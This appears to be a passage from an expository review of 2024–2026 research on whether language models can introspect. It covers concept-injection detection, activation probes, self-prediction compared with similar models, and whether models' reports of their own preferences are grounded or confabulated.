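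Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. *Gate* features make the model answer "no" by default when asked whether it detects one. *Evidence carrier* features in earlier layers respond to an injection and suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates strongly enough, the model reports an injected thought. Naming the thought relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

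To check whether some injections simply push the model toward "yes", researchers injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both triggered detection 23 percent of the time.

The ability to detect injections comes from training after the base model stage. Gemma's base model, which had learned only to continue text, claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B has public versions from each stage of its training, and the first that could tell injections from controls was the one trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on example replies alone was not enough.

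Training also seems to limit this ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals raised the detection rate from 11 to 64 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7 percent. Adding one trained vector to the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no increase in false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a small circuit of attention heads that underlies such reports in three model families, so the mechanism is probably not specific to Gemma.

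A model's statement that it had no earlier expectation is weak evidence that it had none, because developers may have trained it to deny having internal states.

Ferrara (2026) found a wider gap between activations and reports in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models, for example by scaling them, while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The models had up to 15 billion parameters. They then had to say whether anything had changed, and none did better than chance. For the two models tested with several strengths of alteration, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs.

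In the same two models, a linear probe recognised alterations from the activations with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy, so the information was available to report. After Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, the model judged all 200 test cases correctly, including alterations in directions it had not seen in training. Before this training, it gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration, with an AUROC of 0.647. A tester who asks only for yes or no could miss this kind of signal.

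Ferrara concludes that current open-weight models can't introspect on such changes. This conclusion doesn't extend to models in general, since Macar and colleagues found that larger models could detect a different kind of intervention. Ferrara's results do show that a probe's success can't replace a test of what the model reports.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection up to 54 percent of the time but named the right concept at most 14 percent of the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 32 and 13 percent.

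Of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept, 75 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Writing the injected word into the model's earlier reply helped the model name the concept more than it helped the model detect the injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to output that word.

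In the controls, at one of the best settings, injections led Qwen to say 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, but part of its detection rate may still come from a readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

The same split could occur in reports of earlier knowledge. A model might correctly detect that 76 conflicted with its expectation but make up the number it reports having expected. The objection applies less to Lindsey's prefill experiment, where only the pattern that matched the written word had the full effect, so the models must have been sensitive to content. However, they only had to recognise a match, not name what they had been thinking of.

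Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect changes to their internal states or just anything unusual. They added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was "obsessed" with some concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama mostly chose the injection, and Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

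A model could detect its own state without identifying the cause, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A prompt about an obsession presumably changes the activations too, so a model that labels it an injected thought is wrong about the source. But a model could easily make the same mistake in hindsight. After a user mentions 76, the number is active in the model's state. A model that can't tell whether an idea came from the text or from its own processing may report 76 as the answer it was already leaning towards.

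The mechanism that Macar and colleagues describe responds to states that don't fit the conversation, such as those created by concept injection. An ordinary leaning, such as a mild expectation of 80 teeth after a question about teeth, does fit the conversation, so the mechanism might not respond to it.

A model may need little introspection to report accurately on an earlier alteration to its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. When the alteration was four times as large as a typical activation, the finished base model was right 89.6 percent of the time, against 11.1 percent by chance. A linear probe reached 99.1 percent.

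The probe was almost as accurate very early in training (98.3 percent), when the model was still guessing. Even in networks with random weights, a probe found the altered sentence 31.5 percent of the time immediately after the list and 21.5 percent of the time 256 tokens later. An alteration leaves a simple trace that spreads to later text, and a model can learn to read that trace without having a general ability to inspect its earlier states. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7 percent when the injection was made at layer 6 instead of the first layer.

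No study described here has tested whether a model can report an earlier leaning about a fact after learning the answer. Existing methods would be enough to do it:

1. Ask how many teeth an alligator has, and inject the concept of 60 or 90 while the model reads the question.
2. Turn off the injection and reveal that the answer is 76.
3. Ask which number the model had been leaning toward, and have it answer with a letter from a shuffled list, so that the injected number can't simply slip out.

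A report that followed the injected number would draw on the earlier state. As controls, the tester could inject the number after the disclosure or mention it in the text without injecting anything. If the controls had the same effect, the model would not be distinguishing its earlier leaning from other numbers in its context.

### Predicting oneself better than others can

Injection experiments require access to a model's activations. Testing for privileged access by comparing a model's self-reports with a second model's predictions does not.

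In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own replies. A typical question described a prompt and asked what the second character of the model's output would be. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts about that behaviour. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

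Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the second model may have done worse only because it was a different kind of model. A model with different training data or habits predicts the target model poorly even if the target has no insight into itself. For a fair comparison, the second model should be as similar to the target as possible.

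They tested 21 open models without any special training, using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's actual preference comes from the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

actual preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A model's reported preference comes from its answer to a question such as which sentence is better English, and is also measured in log-odds. Song and colleagues correlated each model's reported preferences with its own actual preferences and with those of every other model. Some models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

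If a model had privileged access to its own preferences, its reports should match them better than they match a near-identical model's, but they didn't. Similar models predicted one another better than dissimilar ones did, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. Even within one model, the correlation between reported and actual preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result for news, encyclopedia articles, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

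Both studies can be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity between models, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues add that a trained model may succeed by simulating its own response to the prompt. That would be a kind of privileged access, since no other model can run the same simulation, but it would not involve examining an internal state.

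Binder and colleagues trained models to answer hypothetical questions of the same kind as "Would you have known this?" Their result suggests that training could improve answers to this question, as it did when Zhou and colleagues trained models to say whether a suggestion had changed their answer. The trained model would be predicting what a fresh copy without the answer would say, not remembering what it knew earlier. This prediction could be useful when the model learned the answer in training, so no fresh copy without the answer exists. But nobody could then check whether the skill had carried over from the questions used to train it.

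If Song and colleagues' result extends from grammar to facts, an ordinary model's unaided account of what it would have found likely deserves no more trust than a similar model's estimate. They could test only open models, however, and newer or larger models might do better.

An outsider doesn't have to be a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which models had learned a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but were given a prompt that said the capital was Rome. The researchers used the activations to measure how strongly the learned answer held up, and sorted the results into three groups. Llama 3 70B, given examples, predicted the right group 46 percent of the time, which looked like insight into its own beliefs.

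Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's initial representations of the names "France" and "Rome", with no access to the rest of the prompt or to later layers. The classifier was right 50 percent of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the model was right 48 percent of the time and the classifier 57 percent. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model and the classifier both rely on how common the names are. A model that reports having been sure of Paris before reading about Rome might likewise be relying on how famous Paris is.

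### Accurate reports that nobody trained

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied how self-reports become accurate. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, for example Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character gave random weights to five attributes, such as noise and price, and the model saw only which choices were right. In a separate conversation, where it couldn't consult its earlier choices, the model had to state how heavily it weighed each attribute. It couldn't rely on common sense either, because the weights were random.

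After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well but not to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the reverse of the truth.

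Whether a model reports a preference accurately seems to depend on where it stores that preference. When Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the training layer by layer, the version that reported accurately depended on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate one. They suggest that the mechanisms a model uses to put information into words can only reach information that appears early enough. In a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly, restricting the training to roughly the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

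These reports concern lasting preferences stored in the weights, not a state at a particular moment. They are relevant to hindsight because they show that a model can act on what it has learned long before it can describe it. So a model asked what it would have chosen may answer wrongly even when its choices are consistent.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise grounded reports without checking whether they are true. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, so the accurate models tended to rely more on the same components for both tasks.

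The two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't show whether an individual model's report is grounded. Some accurate models had low scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that it describes its preferences accurately but through a mechanism unrelated to the one that makes its choices.
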